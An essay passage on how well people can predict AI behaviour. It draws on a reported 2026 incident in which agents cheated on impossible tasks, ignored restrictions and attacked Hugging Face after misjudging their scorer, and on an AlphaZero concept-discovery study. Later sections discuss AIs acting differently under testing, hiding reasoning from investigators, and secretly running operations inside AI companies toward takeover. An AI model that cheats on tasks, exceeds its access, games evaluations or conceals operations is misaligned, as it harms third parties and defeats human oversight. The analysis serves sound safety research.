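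A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of METR's report posted on the forum LessWrong, wrote that he had expected AI systems to be deceptive and ruthless in pursuit of fairly arbitrary goals. But he had not accurately predicted how they would reason or recruit each other, or that this would happen in 2026.

This looks like Vingean uncertainty, since people were right about the general direction and wrong about the steps. But a chess spectator can count on Stockfish to find a good way to win, and a similar assumption would have failed for OpenAI's agents. Someone who knew exactly what the agents wanted and assumed they would find the easiest way to get it would have predicted that they would submit the answers they had, without attacking anyone. They targeted Hugging Face because they were wrong about the scorer, much as Claude Mythos 5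 did damage while wrong about whether its targets were real. Predicting the actions of AI systems like these therefore requires knowing their mistakes as well as their goals and abilities.

This weakens one argument for confidence about present systems, but it doesn't support the claim that forecasts of harm have no basis. A person who predicted in June that agents given impossible tasks would cheat, and would ignore restrictions to do it, would have been right. That forecast would have been reason enough to cut off the agents' access to other systems, even without a guess about which company they might attack.

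### Learning from AlphaZero

All these systems are below or near human level at many tasks, so studying them can't show us what it is like to study something far better than us. Chess engines let us do that within one narrow field. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut et al., 2025) examines whether people can learn ideas that AlphaZero uses and human players don't.

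Researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns associated with choosing one line of play over another. They kept a pattern only if it seemed unlike what appears in human games and a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples. They chose chess positions that illustrated each idea and gave them to four leading grandmasters. The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions than on their first attempt.

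Four people are too few to measure the size of the effect, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with unusual positions. But the result is evidence that people can understand at least some of a much stronger mind's reasons. It also helps that the researchers could find these ideas by examining the program, without relying on it to explain them.

The method selected ideas that a weaker player could learn, so we can't use it to measure how much of AlphaZero's skill consists of ideas that no human could learn. Understanding a few of its ideas also wouldn't let a grandmaster predict all its moves or beat it. A chess student can check a new idea by playing it out on the board, but if an AI had a new idea about how to influence an election, people could understand its explanation and still not know whether it would work.

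### From present systems to a superintelligence

Past predictions of weaker systems are a useful guide only to the extent that the conditions that made them possible still hold. Zhou and colleagues could train a program to predict o1's successes because they had the correct answers to 16,108 questions. For some tasks, such as finding a flaw in software, people could still check the answers of a system far more capable than they are. For others, such as judging a strategy for the next ten years, they might have no way to score the AI's past attempts, and so nothing to base a forecast on.

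Predicting across a large gap in ability all at once is like open-loop planning. Suppose people reason through ten generations of AI, and each step has an independent 90% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is about 35%. If they can test each generation before they build the next, they need to be right about only one step at a time. This requires enough time between generations for testing, and systems that behave in tests as they do elsewhere. An AI that knew people were using the tests to decide whether to release it might have a reason to behave differently in them.

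Explaining an incident afterwards could also become harder. METR could reconstruct much of what happened in July because the agents had written their reasoning in more or less readable English. Even so, the reconstruction took a great deal of help from AI, at an estimated cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. People investigating a much more capable group of agents would have to trust other AI systems to read the evidence, some of which might be false. Cotra thinks the agents in July could easily have been more secretive if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of an automatic scorer.

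In late August 2026, she also forecast that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and keep it running. She thinks this could plausibly lead to a takeover as the company handed over more and more of its work. Tests of the agents' abilities could show by the end of February 2027 whether they can do this. It will be harder to find out whether any have done it. Finding nothing could mean that no agents tried, that they tried and failed without anyone noticing, or that they stayed hidden.
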